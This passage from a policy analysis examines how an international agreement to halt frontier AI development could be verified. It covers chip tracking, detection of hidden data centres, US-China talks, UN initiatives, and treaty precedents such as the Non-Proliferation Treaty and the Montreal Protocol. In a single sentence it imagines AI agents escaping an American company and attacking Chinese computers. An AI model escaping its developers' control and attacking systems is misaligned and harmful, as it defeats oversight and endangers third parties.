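The register would soon be out of date if chip factories didn't take part. Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors track AI chips from the factory to the data centre and stop production wherever they can't. TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, so without Taiwan's cooperation most new AI chips would leave the factory untracked.

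The Netherlands matters because an ASML machine can produce chips for many years, whereas AI chips typically last only a few. A country could join the agreement, build an advanced factory and then leave. The draft therefore requires the council's consensus for sales of chipmaking equipment, even between members, so Washington could continue to block sales of EUV machines to China.

Neither supplier needs a seat on the council. Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it says it follows the treaty's principles, and it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its nuclear sites under an arrangement that includes the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for Taiwan's chip factories, which would avoid the question of whether Taiwan is a state.

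The Taiwanese government might still be reluctant to admit inspectors from a body that China partly controlled. It might also fear that Washington would trade away some of its security to get China's signature. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi raised both AI safety and Taiwan when he met Trump in November, and Trump said that the United States didn't support Taiwanese independence. But Taiwan and the Netherlands depend so heavily on the United States that Washington and Beijing together could probably compel them to cooperate.

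### Counting and finding the chips

Chips that have not yet been made are the easiest to count, because inspectors at chip factories, memory plants and packaging plants could record each chip's identifier and check that it arrived at a declared data centre.

Governments could require owners of older chips to report them, then compare the reports with sales records. Smuggling makes this less reliable. The earlier estimate of smuggled compute in China ranged from the equivalent of 290,000 H100s to 1.6 million. If China declared 600,000, American inspectors couldn't tell from the total whether another million were missing, and a million would be enough to do 20 training runs like the illustrative one at once.

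Inspectors would then have to find any undeclared data centres. Scher and colleagues think that 100,000 H100s in one place are hard to hide, and that intelligence agencies can probably find 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Electricity use is one reason for the difference. An H100 uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, so 100,000 use about as much power as 115,000 American homes, while 16 use about as much as 18 homes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists suppliers' records, news reports and social media posts about construction as other possible clues.

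### Inspecting a data centre

Once inside, inspectors could count the chips, check their identifiers and look for signs of tampering. They could also compare the building with its plans to find any hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which Scher co-wrote, describes another check called power accounting. A data centre that declared 10,000 H100s should use about 14 megawatts. If it used 18, it might be hiding nearly 3,000 more chips, although inefficient cooling could also explain some of the difference.

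Much of the equipment for continuous monitoring already exists. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites. However, it is harder for an inspector to check that nobody could copy a model's weights than that nobody could carry chips out of a building.

### Confirming what the chips are doing

A data centre full of declared chips could still carry out forbidden training. Conventional training moves much more data between chips than serving customers does, so inspectors could insist on connections that are fast enough for serving customers but too slow for such training. Measuring power use may also help to tell the two apart.

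Operators could declare what their chips had been doing, and inspectors could repeat a random sample of the work to check the results. If inspectors repeated 1 per cent of the work, they would have a 63 per cent chance of catching an operator who had falsified 100 pieces, and a 95 per cent chance if the operator had falsified 300. But inspectors would learn nothing this way about chips in undeclared buildings, and operators would worry about letting them see their code and data.

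Training a model is also becoming harder to distinguish from using it. Developers now do a lot of their training by having models attempt tasks, and much of that looks like ordinary use. A method that reliably detected training in 2023 may therefore miss some of it now.

Chips could eventually have tamper-resistant features that help with monitoring by recording certain uses or disabling the chip. In 2024, researchers estimated that features able to resist a capable state would take two to five years to develop. More than a year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress, so they kept the same estimate. Adding such features to existing chips might take one to two years if inspectors were already tracking those chips. Until then, inspectors would need to stay on site or make sure the chips were off.

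### Finding hidden research

A few researchers could discover a better algorithm without using enough computing power to attract attention. Scher and colleagues propose detecting such work through intelligence agencies, interviews with researchers, and rewards and protection for whistleblowers. They think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

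Whistleblowing would probably work better in the United States than in China, where revealing a secret state project could mean a long prison sentence. American officials would have to rely more on spying, and might suspect that they knew less about China's compliance than China knew about theirs.

| Task | What exists now | What needs development |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Sales records, identifiers and inspections of factories | A reliable count of smuggled chips |
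| Locating data centres | Satellites, electricity data and suppliers' records | Ways to find sites with fewer than about 1,000 chips |
| Inspecting them | Visits, cameras, seals and power accounting | Chips that clearly show tampering |
| Confirming their use | Slower connections, operators' declarations and switching chips off | Repeat tests that protect secrets, and monitoring built into chips |
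| Finding hidden research | Intelligence, interviews and whistleblowers | Protection that a whistleblower in China could trust |

The whole system could fail if developers learned to train powerful models on thousands of ordinary computers in different places, because methods for monitoring AI chips wouldn't detect that.

A more immediate problem is that the draft agreement, which dates from November 2025, would probably no longer be enough as written. Scher and colleagues thought it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then, partly because existing models didn't seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. Models now do a growing share of AI research, so a halt in December 2026 would have to control how people use existing models as well as stop them from training new ones. They consider controls on use much harder to verify and warn that verification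 may become impossible.

### What the two governments have agreed

Neither government is considering anything this ambitious. Their main understanding before 2026 came in November 2024, when, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, President Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

China's commerce ministry said the two countries held their first AI dialogue during trade talks in September 2026 (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Trump and Xi then met in Washington. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy note in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (2026) that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line.

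The written statements that followed were almost identical. Both governments promised to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. The White House wrote "super intelligence" where the Chinese State Council wrote "AI". The White House also promised another exchange by November, while the State Council promised one in November.

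On 10 November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing those methods would come closer to governing frontier AI than anything the leaders announced after meeting in Shenzhen nine days later.

The two governments have described the Shenzhen meeting differently. In a television interview the next day, Bessent said the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions and not to let AI act autonomously in major military operations. He counted this among the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia (Lawder and Chiacu (2026), in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). But VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included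 the agreement.

The Chinese foreign ministry's account of Shenzhen is broader but contains no specific commitments. It quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control. He had made a similar appeal at the White House in September (The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026)). As Centrum.cz points out, the ministry's account doesn't mention limits on military systems.

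BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a short item from a news aggregator, reports that the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails". According to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026), Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and of moderate rules that wouldn't destroy trillions of dollars of value. He hasn't said what the guardrails are. On the day of the summit, he also rejected global regulation of AI (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). A president can consistently want a limited deal with China and oppose a worldwide system.

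Udinmwen (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the military understanding would work. It isn't clear, for example, whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. The understanding also wouldn't limit how either country trains its models.

The two countries have therefore held the dialogue at least once, but there are no public reports of anyone using the incident channel. If AI agents escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese computers, a quick explanation through the channel might still stop Beijing from mistaking the accident for an act of war. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

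### How China regulates frontier AI

Chinese officials also warn about the dangers that worry American safety researchers. China published its AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 and has since updated it to version 3.0. Version 2.0, from September 2025, already covered loss of human control and the risk of AI helping people acquire nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. But the framework is guidance, so companies don't break the law by ignoring it.

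China's binding rules deal mostly with other problems. Since 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to control what it produces, including political content. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must also complete a security assessment and register its algorithms. These rules exclude systems that developers use only internally, so they wouldn't cover a secret model used to help build its successor. Amodei's proposal and the FRONTIER Act would both cover internal use, but neither is law.

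The Chinese government can influence companies without passing a law, as it did when it discouraged them from buying Nvidia's H200s. It could probably act faster than Washington to order a developer to stop training a model. Foreign governments would find it hard to tell whether such an order existed or how long it would last, so a treaty would need published rules or direct inspection.

China doesn't publicly support leaving AI governance to the two superpowers. When a reporter asked in September whether China's dialogue with the United States would be enough as a global framework, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the United Nations should be the main channel (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). He also said China was willing to keep talking to Washington.

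### Cheating and sudden withdrawal

A hidden data centre could break the agreement only if it were large enough to be useful. At the speed assumed earlier, 10,000 H100s would need almost a year for the illustrative training run, and 1,000 would need nearly ten years. Intelligence agencies can probably find the larger site within that year. The smaller one would be too slow unless secret research produced much better algorithms. Hidden sites are therefore a modest threat to a two-year halt but a serious one to a halt lasting decades.

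Open withdrawal could be faster because the draft lets countries keep their chips. If China left and used a tenth of its compute, it could complete the illustrative run in about three weeks. The United States could, in theory, do it in three days. One such run probably wouldn't produce superintelligence, but the other side would have little time to respond. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them could extend the warning time to a decade or more. Scher and colleagues decided against this because the world would also lose the benefits of existing AI.

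The trust dilemma in *The Manhattan Trap* suggests that fear of a renewed race might keep both countries in the agreement. That fear might not be enough if one of them expected to control superintelligence.

### The American lead

The draft would also require the United States to abandon much of its current policy towards China. Members could normally buy AI chips from each other, so China could get the chips that the United States now tries to withhold. The council could limit total production, and inspectors would watch how China used its purchases. But if the agreement collapsed after five years, China would probably be in a much stronger position than if the embargo had continued.

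Scher and colleagues accept this because they don't think the United States could control superintelligence even if it built it first, so they see very little value in a lead of a few months. But the day after the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said "We must stay ahead" and argued that the best defence against Chinese models was for American companies to remain at the frontier. An official who thinks this way has no reason to give up the lead for a halt, however good the inspections are.

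Both countries might more easily accept a less drastic agreement to slow down together without opening up the chip trade, which would keep each in roughly its present position. China might refuse because it is behind. Washington could offer some chips in return for Chinese restraint, preferably in batches that it could stop delivering if China broke its promises.

### Rule by two powers

The draft would give the United States and China extensive control over research in other countries. Suppose a Brazilian university wanted to train a model with slightly more than 10²² operations, which might cost several thousand dollars in rented chips. The technical body would need access to the project's code and data, and an American and a Chinese inspector at the data centre would both have to approve the training in writing. Either inspector could refuse, even if the Brazilian government thought the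 project was harmless.

Supporters can point out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty also gives a few countries special status, yet it has 191 parties. The draft is fairer in one respect, because the United States and China would have to obey the same training limits as everyone else, whereas the treaty let the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons. Other countries would also be safer if neither superpower could build superintelligence and use it to dominate them.

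But the two could still use the agreement to keep any third country from developing a competitive AI industry, even if they disagreed about many other things. Their greatest power would be over how the halt ended. Scher and colleagues suggest that it might be followed by a single, globally monitored project to develop AI carefully. If the council hadn't admitted any other members by then, the United States and China would decide when that project began and who controlled it.

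## A worldwide agreement

A worldwide agreement would leave no state outside it, and would give other governments a say in decisions that an American and Chinese council would otherwise make for them. If every state joined and kept its promises, the agreement could achieve all five goals. The doubts are whether states would sign anything strict, whether they would comply, and whether so many of them need to take part. Supporters argue that nearly every state should be included because a growing number will be able to build dangerous systems, and because people who bear the risks should help write the rules.

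### Dangerous capabilities get cheaper

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. If a capability takes C operations today and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, it will take C/gᵗ operations after t years. The table uses the example of a capability that needs 10²⁷ operations today, about eight times as many as the illustrative training run described earlier. It shows what that capability would need in three years if H100s run at the speed assumed for that run and cost what they did in 2025.

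| Annual improvement | Operations needed after three years | H100s needed to finish in ten weeks | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁷ | 413,000 | $13 billion |
| Threefold | 3.7 × 10²⁵ | 15,000 | $480 million |
| Sixfold | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 1,900 | $60 million |
| Tenfold | 10²⁴ | 410 | $13 million |

Almost no government could run a project that needs 413,000 chips. A medium-sized European country could run one that needs 15,000, and one of the EU's planned gigafactories could finish it in about 11 days. The countries other than the United States and China together already own enough chips to run roughly 1,600 projects of 1,900 chips each at once.

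The estimates of g already mentioned range from Egan's, which works out at 2.8-fold a year, to IFP's tenfold or more, partly because IFP counts more kinds of improvement. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites a tenfold fall every two years, or 3.2-fold a year. Over three years, the difference between 2.8-fold and tenfold a year compounds to a factor of 44.

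Newcomers may not benefit from these improvements at the full rate, because many of the methods are now secret and managing a large training run takes experience. But they don't need to train a dangerous model if someone else publishes the weights of one.

As existing capabilities become cheaper to train, the set of states needed to pace frontier development hardly changes, but more states become relevant every year to a long halt or to keeping weapons knowledge from terrorists. Ho and colleagues expected this in 2023 and suggested that governments might then have to control inputs such as computing power. Those controls also become harder to enforce as projects shrink, because small clusters are easier to hide.

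Each state's reliability also matters more when more states could host a forbidden project. Suppose each of these states has an independent 2 per cent chance each year of letting one go ahead. With five such states, the chance of at least one project is about 10 per cent a year. With 50 it is 64 per cent, and each state would have to cut its chance to 0.2 per cent to bring the total back to about 10 per cent. An agreement that adds members because they have become able to host a project therefore has to be much stricter than the smaller one it replaces.

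### Whether the rules have to be fair to work

UN secretary-general António Guterres made the argument from legitimacy in Shanghai in July, saying "Every nation needs a seat at the table" (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). The full argument is that frontier AI endangers people in every country, people deserve a say over serious risks that others impose on them, and their governments can speak for them, so every government should help write the rules.

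The premise about danger is plausible, and many countries can do little to protect themselves. According to WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026), a UN scientific panel found that developing countries often depend on AI they cannot build, inspect or adapt.

The premise about governments is weaker, because even if everyone at risk deserves a say, it doesn't follow that every government deserves a veto. Many governments are unelected, and an elected one may still ignore the people most at risk. Giving each state one vote would also give Tuvalu as much say as India. The UN doesn't always consult widely either. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* that the AI for Good Global Commission, which the UN launched in July, includes heads of state and executives from Nvidia and Microsoft but no civil society groups or academics.

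Unfair rules on the pace of frontier development would probably still work, since only the countries with frontier developers have to slow down. Rules that depend on dozens of governments to find small clusters of chips are more vulnerable to unfairness, because a resentful government can neglect its inspections without openly breaking its word.

Self-interest can still lead states to follow rules they resent or consider unjust. Ho and colleagues note that many states follow the Financial Action Task Force's standards against money laundering without being full members, because they think it is in their interest. Countries also close their airspace to flights from places that lack international safety certification, and Ho and colleagues suggest that states could similarly refuse to import AI from countries without a safety certificate.

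Governments also seem to want practical help more than a vote. The UN received more than 1,500 written submissions before its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with skills and infrastructure) first, while most other groups put safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). The think tank Chatham House finds that many developing countries care more about access to AI infrastructure than about having their own rules. A small club that offered cheap access might therefore get more cooperation than a UN body that offered only a seat.

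Legitimacy is thus mostly a separate value from effectiveness, and it is a good reason to include people even when the rules would work without them. The exception is when the goal is to prevent domination, because a group that imposes its rules on everyone else without their consent already dominates them to some extent.

### What the summits and the UN have produced

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China, India and the EU were among the 28 participants that supported its declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". South Korea's summit in 2024 produced two more declarations and a voluntary pledge by companies. In Paris in February 2025, more than 60 countries, including China and India, endorsed a statement, but the United States and Britain refused. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial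 Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) attributes their refusal to the statement's reference to "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The Paris statement had more than twice as many supporters as the Bletchley declaration, but it lacked the United States, which has most of the frontier developers. None of these texts prevents a developer from training a model.

The UN's 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first report on 1 July 2026, after three months' work. Its main warning is that safeguards cannot keep up with AI's growing capabilities, according to the web page for the panel's *Preliminary Report*. The panel also says governments need good evidence before they act but may get it too late. It found more than 40 inconsistent and largely untested sets of rules and guidelines around the world. It calls for common standards and stronger independent evaluation, but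 Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up* notes that the panel's role is scientific and not regulatory.

The panel's next annual report is due in time for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. In the ten months between the two reports, the computation needed to reach a given capability would fall by a factor of 2.5 if it falls threefold a year, and by a factor of nearly seven if it falls tenfold a year.

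The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Representatives from 170 countries attended, according to *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* (Donmez, 2026). It ended with a call for an inclusive and collaborative system of global governance, according to *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (Xinhua, 2026). The Dialogue covers only civilian AI. One of its two chairs, the Estonian ambassador Rein Tammsaar, said the risks were very real but governments shouldn't "stop the innovation". The Dialogue gives small countries a hearing and a common set of facts to start from, but it isn't a negotiation over limits on frontier development.

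### China's organisation and the split at the UN

China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement a year later (Gokce 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*). The signatories include China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos. The organisation will be based in Shanghai, and its official aims are to promote cooperation and to keep AI safe, fair and beneficial. Public summaries of the agreement mention no power to punish members or inspect their data centres.

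China does offer practical help. The day after the signing, Xi announced 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars for developing countries, and proposed cooperation with the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). This is a sensible way to recruit members, since governments put capacity-building first. But only about 15 per cent of the UN's members have signed so far, so the organisation is still a large Chinese-led coalition rather than a worldwide one, and the United States has been trying to keep its partners out of rival initiatives.

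The division was already visible before the organisation existed. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI without a vote, one promoted by the United States and the other by China. The American text's first sponsors were mostly European and other rich countries, while the Chinese text's were mostly developing countries in Africa, Asia and the Middle East. Each resolution led to a "group of friends" to carry on its work. The United States and Morocco lead one with about 70 countries, and China and Zambia lead the other with about 80. Natorski sees a tendency for rich and developing countries to split, and finds that Russia, Iran, North Korea and Belarus have consistently opposed AI resolutions at the UN.

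The two groups' aims don't directly conflict, and a developing country has good reason to accept help from both. The split becomes more serious if each group starts writing its own technical standards, since a Kenyan regulator might then have to choose between American and Chinese safety tests.

### What a global body could do

Ho and colleagues list eight functions that international institutions could perform for advanced AI. The group of 11 included employees of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, as well as Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who now co-chairs the UN panel. The table compares their list with the situation in December 2026.

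| Function | What exists now |
|---|---|
| Research on AI safety | Work by companies and national institutes, with some cooperation |
| Expert agreement on benefits and risks | The UN panel |
| Joint development of frontier AI | Proposals |
| Wider access to AI | Training and aid, including China's offer |
| Safety standards | National and EU laws, and voluntary declarations |
| Help with applying standards | Mostly advice and training |
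| Checks on compliance | National and EU regulators, but no worldwide inspector |
| Control of inputs | Export controls by the United States and some allies |

Worldwide efforts are strongest on functions that don't require any country to give anything up. Ho and colleagues would assign the harder functions to an Advanced AI Governance Organization, which would set standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. They also propose a public-private partnership to share advanced AI with countries that can't build their own. Access to its systems could reward countries for accepting the rules, although the most useful systems might also be the most dangerous to share.

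They are undecided about how many countries should belong at the start. Urgent risks may call for a small group of frontier states, or of aligned states with the right expertise, because broad membership slows decisions. But they warn that a group of like-minded countries may find it harder to bring in others later. A country that joins later has to accept rules that suited the founders, and its government may have spent years telling its people that those rules were illegitimate.

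### Slow talks and weak rules

Annalena Baerbock, then president of the UN General Assembly, said in July that agreement among the UN's 193 members was "almost impossible". Donmez reports that she also told governments not to wait for such an agreement before protecting children from AI. Because she led the world's most inclusive forum, her advice weakens the argument that smaller groups should wait for a universal treaty.

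When every participant has to agree, the most reluctant one decides how strict the result is. Chatham House says that the UN's need for consensus could produce AI rules at the lowest common denominator, which critics already say happened with the UN's Global Digital Compact of 2024. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, is much smaller, but an anonymous negotiator told Natorski that the diplomat in charge of its AI principles still steered the talks towards a text that the United States would accept. Two major countries declined to sign the Paris statement in 2025, even though it was non-binding. A treaty that closed data centres would be far harder to agree on.

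Most international bodies also can't enforce their decisions. General Assembly resolutions on matters like AI, for example, are only recommendations. Chatham House adds that China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential weights and training methods, and that the United States sees no reason to limit its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home. The Chinese objection rules out only some kinds of inspection, since inspectors can count chips without seeing any weights. The American objection is more fundamental, because it can be answered only if Washington comes to believe that other countries' AI is dangerous enough to justify a concession.

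Chatham House thinks a serious system of governance may emerge only in response to a crisis, when doing nothing is clearly worse than cooperating. After the Hugging Face attack, governments agreed to little more than talks and voluntary commitments, so a serious system would probably require a much worse event. By then it might be too late to prevent the harm the agreement was meant to prevent.

### Trump's speech in Shenzhen

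The most immediate obstacle is the US president, Donald Trump. On 19 November, a few hours before his talks with Xi, he told leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meeting in Shenzhen that he opposed global regulation "or anything to control and stifle SI", his administration's abbreviation for super intelligence, and that "we won't allow that to happen". Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* also quotes him as calling AI "almost completely good", but with some bad elements that needed very careful management. The day before, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, had called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk" and said it was past time to develop international frameworks.

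Trump's position means that the United States is unwilling to join a worldwide agreement for now, but it doesn't show that such an agreement would be insufficient if it existed. Without the United States, a treaty with 192 members would have little more power over American developers than a coalition of middle powers would, though China's participation would let it limit Chinese developers.

A future president might take a different view. But a formal treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, so at least 11 Republicans in the new Senate would have to support it. Waiting for a new president also has a drawback, because the computation needed for a given capability will have fallen about tenfold by the time Trump's term ends in January 2029, even at the threefold annual rate.

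### Joining and refraining

States would have different obligations. The United States and China would have to limit their own developers and accept checks. Countries in the chip supply chain would have to control what they sell. Most other states would only have to keep forbidden work off their territory by passing a law against it, keeping a record of large chip clusters and shutting down any forbidden project that appeared. They could do this without having a seat on a council or even signing the treaty.

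A country with hardly any chips and no way to buy more can meet this obligation by doing nothing, but a country with thousands of chips has to act, and its government may lack the skills to tell what a data centre is doing. Ho and colleagues' proposal to help countries apply standards is therefore as important as the standards. If Kenya wants to enforce a ban but has nobody who can inspect a data centre, training a few inspectors will achieve more than signing another declaration.

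The UN Security Council can bind every state without asking each one to ratify an agreement. In 2004 it passed Resolution 1540, which requires all states to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups. A similar resolution could require every state to ban unregistered chip clusters and the publication of certain dangerous models. It would need nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. Trump would probably veto it today, and Russia's record on AI resolutions is discouraging. Many governments have also been slow to carry out Resolution 1540, so a legal duty wouldn't guarantee much inspection.

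How soon a worldwide agreement is needed depends on g, the factor by which the number of chips needed for a given capability falls each year. If g is three, a capability that takes 413,000 H100s today would need only 1,000 in about five and a half years, and intelligence agencies might not find a cluster that small. If g is ten, that would happen in a little over two and a half years. Until then, a smaller group of states could still find most of the places where someone might build such a system, and could use the time to persuade the others.

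## Starting with a few states and adding others

Many who propose coalitions to govern AI acknowledge that the first members would be too few and count on others joining. Amodei would start with democracies, Conjecture and ControlAI with middle powers, and Scher and colleagues with the United States and China. New members would make such a coalition sufficient only if they included the states it could not succeed without. A coalition trying to halt frontier development could add a hundred countries that have no large data centres and be barely closer to its goal.

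### Why countries join clubs

Climate agreements have a similar problem, because countries can free-ride on each other's emissions cuts. In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) looked for a remedy in the theory of clubs, which are voluntary groups whose members share the cost of something they all benefit from. A club needs a benefit that members can share, fees worth paying, a cheap way to exclude or penalise outsiders, and a membership that nobody wants to leave.

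A climate club can't exclude non-members from the benefits of a stable climate, so Nordhaus proposes penalizing them through trade. Members would set a price on carbon dioxide emissions at or above an agreed minimum and charge the same small tariff on all imports from non-members. He tested the idea with a model that divides the world into 15 countries and regions, each of which joins only if doing so raises its own income.

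| Carbon price per ton | Tariff on non-members | Regions that join, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Any price tested | None | 0 |
| $25 | 1 per cent | 9 |
| $25 | 2 per cent or more | 15 |
| $50 | 2 per cent | About 3, with members coming and going |
| $50 | 6 per cent | 13 |
| $100 | 9 per cent | About 4, with members coming and going |

Suppose the price is $25 and all the other rich countries have joined. Without a tariff, the United States would lose $8.2 billion a year by joining. With a 4 per cent tariff it would gain $44.1 billion, because it would escape the tariff and collect one from the remaining outsiders.

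At a carbon price of $100, even a 10 per cent tariff doesn't bring every country in. A higher carbon price makes joining much more expensive but doesn't raise the cost of staying out. The penalty shrinks as countries leave, because fewer members are charging it. Nordhaus also ran the model with the countries that had binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty that didn't penalise outsiders, and cooperation collapsed in every simulation.

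### How an AI club would differ

The link between ambition and membership probably holds for AI too. Common safety tests resemble a low carbon price. They cost developers fairly little, so a modest penalty might persuade most countries to require them. A halt is more like a carbon price of $100, because a country would give up what it may see as its best chance of wealth and military power.

Pax Silica fits this pattern. It had 25 signatories by August, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). Joining requires little of a government and may bring practical benefits, such as Pax Pass, a planned scheme for partners that ship valuable AI goods through Panama. Thirty-five countries signed a separate AI declaration that commits them to favoring pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

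Chips meet one of Nordhaus's conditions better than a stable climate does, because members can refuse to sell them to non-members. But a refusal costs the seller money, whereas a small tariff benefits the country that charges it. In Nordhaus's model, an extra 1 per cent American tariff on Chinese goods raises American income by 0.1 per cent. Refusing one customer costs little while chips are so scarce that another will buy them. If supply caught up with demand, chip companies would have a much stronger reason to lobby against the restrictions.

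Nordhaus assumes that outsiders don't retaliate, because his treaty would change trade law to forbid it. China has already shown with rare earths that it will retaliate. The governments in his model also care only about their own incomes. A government that cares more about its power relative to a rival's may turn down a deal that would make both richer. A chip embargo also weakens as the outsider learns to make its own chips, whereas a tariff hurts for as long as it is in force.

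The most important difference is that a halt follows the weakest-link rule and emissions cuts don't. A climate club with 13 of the 15 regions achieves a lot, but an AI halt with that many would achieve almost nothing if the missing two were the United States and China. Nordhaus says his model leaves out catastrophic thresholds, such as a level of emissions beyond which damage is unlimited. He thinks that several different groups of countries might keep the world below such a threshold, and that an agreement might survive one departure but not several.

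### Four precedents

Governments have built several regimes to control a technology by starting with some countries and adding others. The nuclear regime, for example, consists of a treaty and a suppliers' group.

| Group | First members | Later members | Main rivals at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 43 ratifications needed to take effect, in 1970 | 191 | Soviet Union inside, China outside |
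| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 7, in 1975 | 48 | Soviet Union inside |
| COCOM | The United States and a few European allies, in 1949 | 17 | Soviet Union outside |
| Montreal Protocol | 24 countries and the European Economic Community, in 1987 | Every member of the UN | United States and Europe both inside |
| Intelsat | Fewer than 20, in 1964 | More than 100 by the mid-1980s | Soviet Union outside |

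The Non-Proliferation Treaty couldn't take effect until the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 40 other states had ratified it. States without nuclear weapons joined to get help with nuclear power and some assurance that their neighbours wouldn't build bombs. Many also had a superpower's protection, or came under pressure from one. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three acquired nuclear weapons.

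The treaty did not stop suppliers from undercutting each other's conditions. *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Reitmann, 2025) describes how seven of them met in London after India's first nuclear test, in 1974, to agree on common export standards. According to the Wilson Center, which has studied declassified American documents, Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, authorised the secret diplomacy that led to the group. The Soviet Union was a founding member. If it had stayed out, a country that couldn't buy a reactor from the West could have asked Moscow for one.

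Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group are supposed to refuse nuclear trade with governments that don't accept international inspections, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance*. The group's own history dates the strictest version of this condition to 1992, which was 22 years after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect. Under that version, a country without recognised nuclear-weapon status has to open all its nuclear facilities to inspection before it can buy, but the group exempted India in 2008.

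The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or COCOM, kept weapons, advanced machinery and computers from the Soviet bloc. Its members feared the Soviet Union and, under a 1951 American law, risked losing American aid if they sold it strategic goods. The committee still had trouble getting its members to comply. In 1957 Britain dropped the extra restrictions on trade with China despite American objections. In the early 1980s a Japanese company and a Norwegian one supplied equipment that helped the Soviet Union make quieter submarine propellers.

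COCOM probably helped keep the Soviet Union behind in computing, where Soviet engineers resorted to copying IBM's designs. But it offered Moscow no terms for joining, so adding members couldn't turn it into a system of mutual restraint. The Soviet Union did accept limits on nuclear missiles, but through separate talks with the United States. COCOM closed in 1994, and Russia was a founding member of its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement. Wassenaar is broader but weaker, because its members can't veto one another's sensitive exports as COCOM's could.

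The Montreal Protocol limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals in refrigerators and aerosols that were destroying the ozone layer. It comes closest to the kind of club Nordhaus has in mind. Members banned imports of CFCs from non-members and later extended the restrictions to exports and to products containing the chemicals. A country that stayed out risked losing its supplies and its foreign customers. American and European producers dominated the industry, so once the treaty covered both, neither had to fear losing its market to the other.

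China and India held out at first because they didn't want to pay for a problem that rich countries had mostly caused. In 1990 members created a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992. The trade restrictions and the fund worked together, and it is hard to separate their effects. Companies were also developing affordable substitutes for CFCs, whereas a country that halts frontier AI development has no substitute for it.

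Intelsat ran a global network of communications satellites. Countries joined because membership gave them a share in a service that few could have built alone. The United States held about 61 per cent of the votes at first, but the founding agreement was explicitly temporary, and a permanent one reduced American control in 1973. The Soviet Union was eligible to join, but it would have had little say because votes depended on expected use of the network and it made few international calls. It could launch its own satellites, so in 1971 it founded a rival organisation, Intersputnik, with eight allies. Intelsat kept growing, and the Soviet Union joined in the early 1990s. Intelsat is a limited precedent for AI because Intersputnik did it little harm, while a rival AI programme could defeat a halt.

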